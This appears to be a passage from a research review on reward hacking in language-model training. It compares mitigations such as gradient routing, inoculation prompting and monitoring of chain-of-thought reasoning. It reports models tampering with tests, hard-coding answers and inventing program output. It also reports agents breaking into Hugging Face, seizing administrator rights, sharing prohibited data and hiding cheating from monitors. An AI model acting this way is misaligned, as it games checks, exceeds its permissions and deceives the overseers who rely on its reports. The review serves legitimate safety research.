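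Training the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the gate. A language model would need two extra training runs for every suspicious answer or group of answers, which would take far more compute.

### What each method has to know

| Method | What the developer must supply | What would leave it blind |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Preferred and rejected answers, and a reward model whose activations the Auditor can read | Exploits that the Hacker doesn't find, that earn no more than preferred answers, or that human raters liked |
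| GRIFT | A judge for 32 answers, and a model that hacks sometimes but not nearly always | Exploits too rare to form a group, or so common that they fill both |
| Trusted directions | Clean worked solutions | Exploits that the model can learn through the trusted directions |
| Modification-Considering Value Learning | Experience without hacking, and a way to simulate the results of actions | Exploits that the reward model already values, or whose reward it predicts correctly |
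| Gradient regularisation | Nothing beyond the reward | Exploits that pay reliably despite small changes to the model |

Trusted directions and Modification-Considering Value Learning use examples of honest work instead of examples of cheating. Honest examples are easier to collect when the exploit is unlabelled, but a developer who doesn't know the exploit may not notice it in the supposedly clean data. In Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data, a tiny share of cheating solutions was enough to make later hacking much more likely. Such a small share might hardly affect the main directions of a clean run, but Deng and colleagues did not test contaminated solutions. For the simulated robots, experience from random actions was clean enough because the exploits were hard to trigger by chance, but data from a language model that already cheats occasionally might not be.

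The BigMath experiments also contain only one built-in way to cheat, the leaked answer. They show that a gate or restriction can work against an exploit without examples of it. But they don't test whether the model would switch to another exploit, as Ward and colleagues' penalised models did, if that exploit fit the clean directions or fell into the honest group.

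## Experiments that route the update instead of changing the reward

Gradient routing leaves the reward unchanged and controls only which parameters store what the model learns from flagged answers. This is meant to remove the incentive that drove Ward and colleagues' penalised models to cheat undetected. The developer later deletes those parameters. The method helps against an unlabelled exploit only if the deleted parameters also held most of what the model learned from unflagged hacks, or if such hacks never become common.

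### Confining what a network learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method as a general way to control which part of a network learns from which data. For each training example, they replace the output a of a chosen layer with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The sum equals a for any m, so the network's answer doesn't change. With m = 1, the example trains the layer as usual. With m = 0, the parameters that produce a learn nothing from it.

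Their procedure has three steps: expand, route and ablate. In one experiment, they tried to keep a small language model from learning about forests. They trained it on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added new neurons, routed the updates from certain words in the forest stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When they labelled only some of the forest stories and treated the rest as ordinary, this removed more knowledge of forests than filtering out the labelled stories did. The model also got worse at other stories, and this effect grew as they routed more data.

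Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Labelled examples build features in the new neurons, and these features also activate on similar unlabelled examples. Since the features already reduce the model's errors there, the other parameters have less to learn. A comparison with a rival method, which gave labelled forest stories their own module and switched it off for all other stories, supports this account. Deleting the module removed knowledge only when every forest story had a label, as one would expect if absorption requires the module to be active on the unlabelled stories too.

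Absorption can extend beyond the labelled kind of data. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. In a larger model, they routed 20 word fragments related to virology to one region, deleted that region, and then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two virology documents. Its loss (prediction error) was 0.182 higher on virology text but only 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 fragments from the loss calculation reduced the virology increase only slightly, to 0.171.

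They also tried a small reinforcement-learning task in which an agent moves through a grid containing a diamond, which it should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. The trainer can tell them apart only on supervised squares, and the agent can see which squares those are. When trained with a penalty for reaching supervised ghosts, the agent learned to avoid them and head for nearby unsupervised ghosts. For routing, they gave the agent one sub-network for diamonds and another for ghosts. Supervised episodes updated only the matching sub-network, unsupervised episodes updated everything, and after training they used only the diamond sub-network. With 5% of squares supervised, this did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision. But the labels here confirmed good behaviour as well as bad, which an exploit detector doesn't do, because an unflagged answer may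 still be a hack.

### How many labels can be missing

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption more precisely. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing its knowledge of Spanish. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. Labelled Spanish stories updated only these reserved parameters. For a quarter of the English stories, they switched the reserved parameters off during training so that the model would still work without them. The remaining stories, including any unlabelled Spanish ones, updated all the parameters.

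Their measure, leakage, compares what the model still knows after deletion with what an ordinary model would have learned:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but ended up knowing about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Larger models leaked less, which is encouraging, but the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters.

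Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. In a model trained with complete labels, they checked which parameters a new, unlabeled story would update. Spanish stories updated the reserved parameters much more strongly than English stories did, but both languages updated the other parameters by nearly the same amount. They suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. The evidence from low leakage that routing works is stronger than the evidence from the gradients that absorption explains why.

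These missing labels were random, so the unlabelled Spanish was just like the labelled Spanish. An experiment with Wikipedia comes closer to a blind spot, because the classifier gave each article one topic and plenty of biology appears in articles about medicine or chemistry. Shilov and colleagues routed only the biology articles, yet the routed model predicted biology text worse than a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. On general topics, the routed model performed like an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing power.

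False alarms also matter. Shilov and colleagues varied them in their routing experiments with the bilingual stories, although the researcher behind the vampire experiment believed that nobody had. When the classifier missed some Spanish, routing removed more Spanish than filtering did at most of the error rates they tried, with the largest gains at a recall of 40% to 80%. Routing usually reduced English performance more than filtering did, but the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, have since used routing to put dangerous knowledge into modules that a developer can switch on for trusted users.

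All of these language models learned from fixed text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so the gate also affects which exploits appear in that data.

### One training step with two adapters

Ward and colleagues call their version GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). They freeze a pretrained model and add two adapters, each made of extra neurons in every layer. The retain adapter is meant to learn the task and the forget adapter to learn the cheating. Neither affects the model's answers at first, because their output weights start at zero. Together they add about 0.7% to Qwen3-8B's parameter count.

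At each step, the model answers a batch of prompts with both adapters on, the environment assigns rewards, and the detector flags some of the answers. The model also answers a smaller batch of prompts from an anchor environment, a related set of tasks with no known loophole, with the forget adapter off. The flags then decide which adapters each answer updates:

| Answer | Adapters switched on | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
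|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Flagged | Both | None | Doubled |
| From the anchor environment | Retain only | Normal | None |

The doubling keeps the detector from acting as a hidden penalty. An ordinary answer updates two adapters of equal size, but a flagged answer can update only one, so without the doubling it would have about half the effect, and detected exploits would spread more slowly than undetected ones. The Adam optimiser divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which would largely cancel the doubling, so Ward and colleagues base that estimate on the gradients before routing.

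They also change the average in GRPO's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the unflagged answers in the group) / standard deviation of all rewards in the group

If the detector flags the whole group, the mean covers every answer. The earlier group of four had one flagged hack (A), one missed hack (B) and two honest failures, with rewards of 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean of the unflagged rewards is 1.5, and the standard deviation of all four is also 1.5. Each hack therefore has an advantage of +1.33, and each failure has −0.67. The earlier table gave +1.00 and −1.00 for routing because it used the ordinary mean. With those values, the advantages of the three answers that train the retain adapter would add up to −1, so the update would discourage more than it encouraged. Ward and colleagues found that this harmed the model that remains after deletion. With the new mean, the three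 advantages add up to zero.

Equally successful hacks on the same prompt have the same advantage whether or not the detector flags them, so the model gains nothing by switching from A to B. But B still earns its full reward and updates the retain adapter.

The formula also implies that, within each group, the advantages that train the retain adapter are the ones filtering would give, multiplied by a constant. (In the example, filtering gives +1.41 and −0.71.) Any protection that routing adds against missed exploits must therefore come from another source. The most likely source is the forget adapter, because it influences both the answers the model writes and the gradients those answers produce. The anchor tasks may also help.

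### Countdown-Code before and after deletion

For Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues used the same starting model and partial detector as in their penalised runs. Each step used 1,024 answers from Countdown-Code and 64 from the anchor tasks, which were LeetCode problems without a loophole. They repeated the routed run with eight random seeds.

Before deletion, the routed model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38% of its answers. After deletion, it hacked in 1.6% of answers, counting every kind of exploit, compared with 4.7% for the starting model and roughly 28% for the penalised one. It also solved 79.2% of problems on the version of the task without the loophole, compared with 60.2% for the starting model. Ward and colleagues describe this 19-point gain elsewhere in the paper as roughly 16 points.

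In a control run, the experimenters let every answer update both adapters and then deleted one. This model solved about as many problems but hacked in about 22% of its answers, which shows that the routing itself mattered. Training only on the anchor tasks did not teach the model to hack and improved its Countdown performance only slightly, so practice on LeetCode can't account for the gain.

The comparison with the penalty is less reliable than the comparison with the control without routing, because the penalised runs used three times the learning rate of the routed runs, while the control used the same rate. Higher rates made exploits spread more in the tiny multiplication model of Li and colleagues. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to cheat during training and drops the instruction afterwards, did as well as routing in the variant where cheating was rewarded on only half of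 the prompts.

The 1.6% in the Countdown-Code result is also weaker evidence about unlabelled exploits than it appears, because the routed model never started removing checks or altering problems, even before deletion. Routing prevented the switch that the penalty had caused, which is valuable, but the run can't show whether deletion would have removed these exploits if the model had learned them.

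### Cheating that spilled over to other problems

The same models provide a partial test of removal on the adapted HumanEval and LeetCode problems. The table gives percentages. Performance is the share of problems solved on HumanEval and the share of hidden tests passed on LeetCode.

| Model | HumanEval: all hacks | HumanEval: performance | LeetCode: all hacks | LeetCode: hard-coded answers | LeetCode: performance |
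|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4 | 60.5 | 11.5 | 8.8 | 28.7 |
| Routed, before deletion | 8.7 | 67.0 | 39.6 | 30.8 | 27.2 |
| Routed, after deletion | 1.2 | 68.9 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 31.3 |
| Two adapters without routing, after deletion | 3.0 | 72.5 | 24.5 | 19.1 | 29.0 |
| Trained on the anchor tasks only | 0.7 | 75.1 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 |

Hard-coding is the most informative case because the detector never flagged it and it was impossible in Countdown-Code. The routed model still hard-coded 30.8% of its LeetCode answers before its forget adapter was deleted, and deleting the adapter brought this below the starting rate. The penalised models hard-coded about as often but had no adapter to delete. The forget adapter had evidently learned something broader than how to write an always-passing test.

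The anchor tasks may have contributed, because they gave the retain adapter honest practice on LeetCode problems. But the control without routing appears to have had the same practice, and it still hard-coded 19.1% of its answers.

The hard-coding was a side effect of learning other hacks, as it was in the penalised models, and here most of those hacks were flagged. An unlabelled exploit that earns reward at every step is harder to contain, because each use of it also trains the retain adapter.

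### Exploits that the detector misses throughout training

The six toy environments test that harder case. In some of them, the full model kept producing undetectable hacks until training ended. It did not avoid the detectable forms, which confirms that routing had removed the incentive to evade the detector. After deletion, the rate of hacks, including undetectable ones, fell to about zero in all six environments. The remaining model still did better at the real task than the starting model, though often worse than a penalised one.

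Ward and colleagues changed the standard method here because separate anchor tasks were hard to design for such a small model. For a fifth of the answers, they used the same environment with the forget adapter off and a penalty of 2 on flagged answers. The detector therefore affected some of the reward, and the retain adapter had some incentive to learn the hidden forms. It didn't learn them, probably because the model rarely produced them with the forget adapter off. Another version used anchor prompts on which cheating earned nothing. The deployed models again did not hack, even with 16 ordinary answers for every anchor answer. However, some of their honest improvement may have come from the anchor prompts.

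Routing often still reduced hacking a great deal when the detector flagged only a random tenth of the hacks it could recognise. In some runs, the hack rate after deleting the forget adapter fell only once the full model's reward had stopped rising, so a developer who stopped training at that point might have deleted the adapter too early.

The most instructive result is a failure in the addition environment, where the detector normally flags "indeed" and misses the other three emphasis words. When the experimenters swapped the flagged and missed forms, the routed model hacked about 60% of the time even after deletion. A similar swap in cities_qa and persona_qa did little harm, which Ward and colleagues attribute to the detector still flagging a substantial share of the hacks. In the addition environment, the swapped detector presumably flagged too few examples to shape the forget adapter.

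The small number of flagged hacks can't be the whole reason, since catching one hack in ten was often enough when the misses were random. In that case, the flagged hacks contained the same words as the missed ones, so what the forget adapter learned applied to both. After the swap, the adapter had to learn from a few examples of certain words and handle hacks containing a different, more common word. A developer can't check for this in advance when the most common exploit is unlabelled.

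### A larger model trained on finished examples

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates existing answers and earns no reward. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on sessions from Terminal Wrench, a collection in which frontier models work on multi-turn computing tasks, sometimes honestly and sometimes by exploiting the grader. Half of the training sessions were hacks. They labelled a random fifth of the hacks and left the rest in with the honest sessions, so about 44% of the unlabelled data was hacks. For anchor updates they used a random 1% of the unlabelled data, including any hacks in it.

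They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with exploitable graders, using a language model to judge whether each solution cheated. To make cheating more frequent, they added a long instruction to look for weaknesses in the grader and avoid the intended solution. Under this instruction, the routed model never hacked. The untrained model hacked on roughly 30% of the tasks, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A model with two adapters but no routing hacked on roughly 80%, even after they deleted one of the adapters. The routed model also produced as many correct solutions as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

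Zero hacks in 99 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the experimenters trained only one model per method. Without the instruction, most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, so the test could hardly distinguish them, and the two-adapter model without routing solved more tasks honestly than the routed one. The labels were a random sample of the hacks, so the experiment also didn't test what happens when a detector systematically misses some kinds of hack.

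Surprisingly, routing beat perfect filtering under the instruction. Deleting the forget adapter can't remove a tendency that the frozen original model already had, so the retain adapter must have learned to work against cheating. This could happen if the forget adapter pushes the model towards hacks during training and the retain adapter has to counteract this on honest examples. After deletion, only the push towards honesty would remain. The same process might explain why the Countdown-Code model ended up below its starting hack rate, but nobody has tested this explanation. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that won't hack when told to is also failing to follow instructions, which a developer may not want.

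### Why the remaining model might not learn missed exploits

Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms, one of which they call pre-empting exploration. If the model already earns full reward through a flagged exploit, an exploit the detector misses offers no improvement and stays rare. This fits Countdown-Code, where always-passing tests spread and the other exploits didn't. It also fits the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, where a second exploit could displace an established one only if the judge accepted it more often.

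This protection depends on the flagged exploit earning at least as much reward as the missed one. If always-passing tests had worked on only some problems, removing checks might have become common on the rest. The developer must also let the model cheat openly during training, and penalizing the flagged exploit would weaken the protection. Pre-emption can't explain the results for Qwen3-32B, whose training data was fixed, or for the toy environments where missed hacks persisted.

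Inoculation would work by shrinking the retain adapter's updates. The model computes its loss with both adapters on, so if the forget adapter has already made a missed hack likely, the retain adapter learns little from another example of it. For a single choice between options, the gradient that raises the chosen option's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the option's current probability. The gradient at a probability of 90% is therefore a ninth of the gradient at 10%.

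A related method relies on this effect alone. It trains an adapter on the undesired behaviour, freezes it, trains the rest of the model with it in place and then removes the adapter. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports that such adapters suppress undesired traits better on average than several other methods, though the basic version keeps less of the desired behaviour. Ward and colleagues tested a fixed adapter with Qwen3-32B, and GRAFT did better. They conclude that inoculation by a fixed adapter does not fully explain the result, although they ran each method only once.

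Absorption means that a missed hack mainly changes the forget adapter, even though it updates both adapters. If the forget adapter already contains features for cheating, the update may strengthen those features and leave the retain adapter largely unchanged. The low leakage in Shilov and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this. The evidence in reinforcement learning is weak. Ward and colleagues examined gradient sizes in some exploratory toy runs and did not find the strong separation between adapters that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

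The mechanisms imply different outcomes for a missed exploit that the model learned before routing began. Pre-emption would offer little protection because the exploit is already established. Inoculation and absorption could not remove the exploit from the frozen model, but they could still limit further learning, though only if the forget adapter's features for flagged hacks also apply to the missed one.

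### How routing can fail

Because routing never makes cheating less rewarding, the full model can end up cheating on every answer, which leaves the retain adapter no honest solutions to learn from. This happened in the harder sorting task, where a penalty gave slightly better results. Averaging rewards over only the unflagged answers adds to the problem. If the detector flags fifteen of sixteen answers and the last one is a correct solution, its reward equals the average, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

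Deleting the forget adapter can also remove some of what the model learned about the task, because honest answers update both adapters. On four less familiar versions of the HumanEval and LeetCode prompts, where the routed model hacked little even before deletion, deleting the adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points.

Anchor tasks are meant to limit such damage. In Countdown-Code, leaving them out made little difference, and three runs without them averaged 77.8% solved and 0.4% hacked. In the toy environments, honest performance without anchors fell to nearly zero in two cases and below the starting model in a third. But a developer who doesn't know all the exploits can't be sure that an environment is free of them. An unnoticed exploit in the anchor tasks would be especially harmful in reinforcement learning, because training on it would update the retain adapter with the forget adapter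 switched off. Ward and colleagues suggest using simpler tasks as anchors, with graders that a developer can check thoroughly.

Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, which add a small correction to an existing weight matrix, and found that these kept the two behaviours less separate. When two adapters correct the same matrix, a given change has the same effect in either one. In the limiting case where each correction can be any matrix, an unflagged answer gives both the same gradient, so they learn the same thing from it. Adapters with their own neurons don't have this problem.

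Ward and colleagues don't present routing as a replacement for penalties. A developer with several detectors could use the ones that are hard to evade for penalties and the weaker ones for routing.

### Replacing the labels with a starting point

The researcher who tested concept directions on Qwen3-4B found them too imprecise for choosing which answers to route, and then tried to do without flags. If absorption is strong enough, the hacks might collect in one adapter on their own once it has a head start on cheating.

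The researcher split a LoRA adapter into two halves, initializing one with the direction from honest to hacked code, taken from synthetic pairs, and the other with the opposite direction. The method also used activations from the task to choose these starting values. Every answer then updated both halves, with no detector and no gate. These runs avoided the ready-made hacks that had spoiled the earlier experiment. After 30 steps, the model hacked at a rate of 0.529. Resetting the half that had started in the hacking direction cut this to 0.195, a reduction of about 63%. After the reset, the solve rate was 0.172.

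In a control run, the researcher reversed the signs, keeping the half that had started in the hacking direction and resetting the other. If the head start determined where the hacks collected, the remaining model should have hacked much more. Its hack rate was 0.22 and its solve rate was 0.15. The researcher sees some effect of the sign, but the two hack rates differ by less than one prompt in a test of 32.

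Much of the reduction may come from undoing half of the training. Ward and colleagues' control without routing also suggests this. With one adapter removed, its model hacked far less than a model trained without any gate, even though nothing had sorted the hacks into that adapter. The forum experiments included three other ways of setting the starting values, and none prevented hacking, but those runs kept the whole adapter. A run that split the adapter, gave both halves neutral starting values and then reset one half would show whether the synthetic pairs contributed anything.

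## What developers report from production training

Anthropic and OpenAI run reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks with exploits that nobody planted, and they use several countermeasures at once. Almost all the evidence about these runs comes from the companies, and outsiders can't repeat the training with one countermeasure removed. Inoculation prompting, one of the countermeasures, needs neither a detector nor a second set of parameters.

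### Permitting the exploit instead of detecting it

Suppose the developer ended each prompt in the LeetCode environment with a statement that only the grader's verdict matters, however the program obtains it. A program that overwrites run_tests() would then be following instructions. After training, the developer would remove the statement and hope the model had learned to cheat only with permission.

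An inoculation prompt is added before the model answers, so nobody has to decide which answers cheated. The prompt doesn't have to name an exploit. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic describes one that encourages the model to maximise its performance on objective grading criteria. That wording covers unforeseen exploits as well as familiar ones. But inoculation doesn't reduce cheating during training and may increase it, which would leave the model with fewer honest solutions to learn from.

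The results so far are mixed. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied hacking in Anthropic's production coding environments. According to Anders and Alex in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, the models in that study became somewhat misaligned in other ways even with inoculation prompting, and they still hacked after training. Anders and Alex say the first version of Wong and colleagues' LeetCode study had a similar result. They also say that Claude Opus 4.6, which they think Anthropic probably trained with inoculation, still cheats on impossible tasks.

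They suggest that training may teach the model to ignore the permission. If every training prompt recommends hacking, a model that hacks without checking the prompt gets the same reward as one that checks first, and checking uses some of the model's computation. The model could then hack with or without permission, so removing the permission from the prompt would change little. This would affect both labelled and unlabelled exploits.

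Anders and Alex propose another safeguard that needs no labels. Before reinforcement learning, the developer would give the model a harmless desire to score well on the current task, so that any hacking in training would strengthen that desire and not something more dangerous. After training, the developer would tell the model that it will get the top score whatever it does, leaving it no reason to cheat. This would not stop exploits learned as reflexes, such as always ending a program early with sys.exit(), because they don't depend on wanting a high score. They published the idea before they had any experimental results.

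### Hack rates on tasks with no honest solution

Some evaluations give a trained model a task that is impossible to do honestly. The model can pass only by cheating, so counting passes also catches exploits that nobody has labelled. Counting a detector's flags instead can miss those exploits.

*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, gives the following hack rates on impossible tasks:

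| Task and instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row. Oddly, Opus 4.6 hacked more on computer use when told not to hack, which may be noise or an error in the summary. These tasks were separate from the training environments, so the rates reflect behavior that carried over to new tasks, as in the transfer tests on small models.

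The cause of the drop is unclear because the two models differ in much more than how Anthropic dealt with hacking, and no published result covers a Mythos Preview trained without those countermeasures. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use, since an honest attempt at an impossible task can never pass, which makes the incentive to cheat unusually strong.

### Reviewing the training transcripts

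Developers can also look for exploits in the training record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated review of roughly 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of reinforcement learning. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarised the transcripts, then condensed the summaries to show both common and rare behaviour. Various Claude models also read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the models' most notable claims.

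This kind of review can find unlabelled exploits because it doesn't start from a list of known ones. It found some cases where the model edited or deleted tests to pass, tried to satisfy the grading criteria it had inferred instead of doing the task, or invented the output of programs it had not run. Anthropic had seen all of these behaviours in earlier models, and even test tampering, which developers have known about for years, had not disappeared. The review gives no rates for these behaviours, so readers can't tell whether they had become rarer.

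The clearest pattern was that Opus 5 gave confident answers its reasoning did not support. In a cube-folding puzzle, it guessed B because B is the usual answer to such puzzles, then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent. When estimating how likely a codebase was to compile, it settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning but answered 0.82 without explaining the change.

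It is hard to say whether either case is an exploit. A grader that checks only the answer letter rewards a lucky guess as much as a worked solution, so training can reinforce guessing along with a false account of how the model reached the answer. The change from 0.85 to 0.82 could be an attempt to satisfy the grader or an error. A detector built to catch test tampering would flag neither case.

The sample size limits which exploits the review can find. If the 400 full transcripts were a random sample, they would have a 98% chance of including an exploit that appears in 1% of episodes, but only a 33% chance of including one that appears in 0.1%. The 1.5 million episodes would contain about 1,500 examples of the rarer exploit, but the summarising model would have to flag it as unusual, and a convincing exploit might look like a legitimate solution.

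The transcript may also leave out part of the model's thinking. During internal use, a version of Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command that its instructions explicitly forbade. Anthropic examined the episode with a tool that translates internal activations into text. The output suggested that the model was considering how a grader might see its actions, although this was not a training environment. Such translations can be wrong, but if this one is right, a judge that reads only the transcript could miss the motive.

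### Exploits that OpenAI found by looking back

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the solutions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how its researchers then searched millions of earlier training and evaluation episodes and found that the models had been gaming some training tasks in ways OpenAI had not previously identified.

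In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the hidden copy was stored, used it to access the original program, and copied that program into its answer. The answer matched perfectly and earned a reward, so training reinforced the exploit.

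Another agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights. It used those rights to take control of the machine and change the time directly, and it too received a reward.

The researchers found that these kinds of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication by agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. As in Ward and colleagues' transfer tests, the total alone would have been misleading.

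OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training. Its models practise working together through an official collaboration tool, and this seems to have taught them to look for other agents even when the tool was off. Using the tool was allowed, so a gate on known exploits would not be expected to flag it. Similarly, when Wong and colleagues filtered out every true hack, the model still learned, from programs that solved the problem, to replace tests.

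OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, which excludes any hack that nobody has noticed. The search after the incident had the same limitation to a lesser degree. The researchers had adjusted their methods to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack, which in effect gave them labelled examples, but they could still have missed unrelated exploits in the same runs.

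While OpenAI was patching the exploits it knew of, others spread during training. This is the most direct production evidence about unlabelled exploits, and it is discouraging. However, patching exploits is different from gating the training signal. OpenAI also has no comparison run in which it left the known exploits unpatched, so it is unclear whether the patches slowed or sped up the spread of the others.

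Agents may look for new exploits partly because they cannot solve the tasks they are given. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI considers this a major reason why agents began probing their surroundings. The agents turned a shared software store into a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. This agrees with the small-scale finding that models hack more when training problems are hard. It also suggests that fixing broken tasks could prevent some exploits that nobody has identified.

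### Repairing, penalising and monitoring

Both companies put much of their effort into repairing environments. In a later statement on its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Once a flaw is fixed, the developer doesn't need a detector for it, but must first know about it to fix it. Removing an entire environment also removes any exploits in it that nobody has found.

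Faulty training tasks are hard to fix at scale. OpenAI tries to fix them, but says that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Repairs therefore tend to leave some exploits in place, and more capable models are better at finding them.

OpenAI also plans to penalise misaligned behaviour more, by using alignment reward models, which score behaviour for safety, throughout reinforcement learning. It intends to make these reward models more sensitive and more consistent across tasks. This amounts to a gate with a general detector, and one reward model can cover many environments whose flaws nobody has found or repaired. However, the models being trained may learn to evade it, as models did in Wong and colleagues' experiments, and OpenAI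 would then lose a source of warnings. OpenAI also points out that a good agent should sometimes find a shortcut, so a stricter reward model could discourage useful work.

The case for keeping some detectors out of the reward depends largely on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) found that a model penalised when its reasoning showed a plan to cheat could learn to hide the plan and keep cheating. Written reasoning can be useful when the model doesn't hide its plans. In OpenAI's search, some agents tried to mislead the automated graders by tampering with their own outputs or message logs, and described these attempts very openly in their reasoning.

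OpenAI is therefore extending its monitoring of reasoning to reinforcement learning for its frontier models. These monitors alert staff, who can stop a run. OpenAI says its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though it expanded and revised that system after the attack. After an alert, someone still has to repair the environment or change the training to suppress the exploit, and by then the model may already have learned it.

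Keeping a model's reasoning hidden from the reward function has also proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts several failures. In the largest, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic took a long time to notice it.

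OpenAI made a similar mistake in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, where it also showed the reasoning to the language models that graded answers. OpenAI investigated and presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. Even so, a transcript review that finds little cheating is less reassuring after such a mistake, because the model may have learned from the reward to leave its cheating out of the reasoning that reviewers read.
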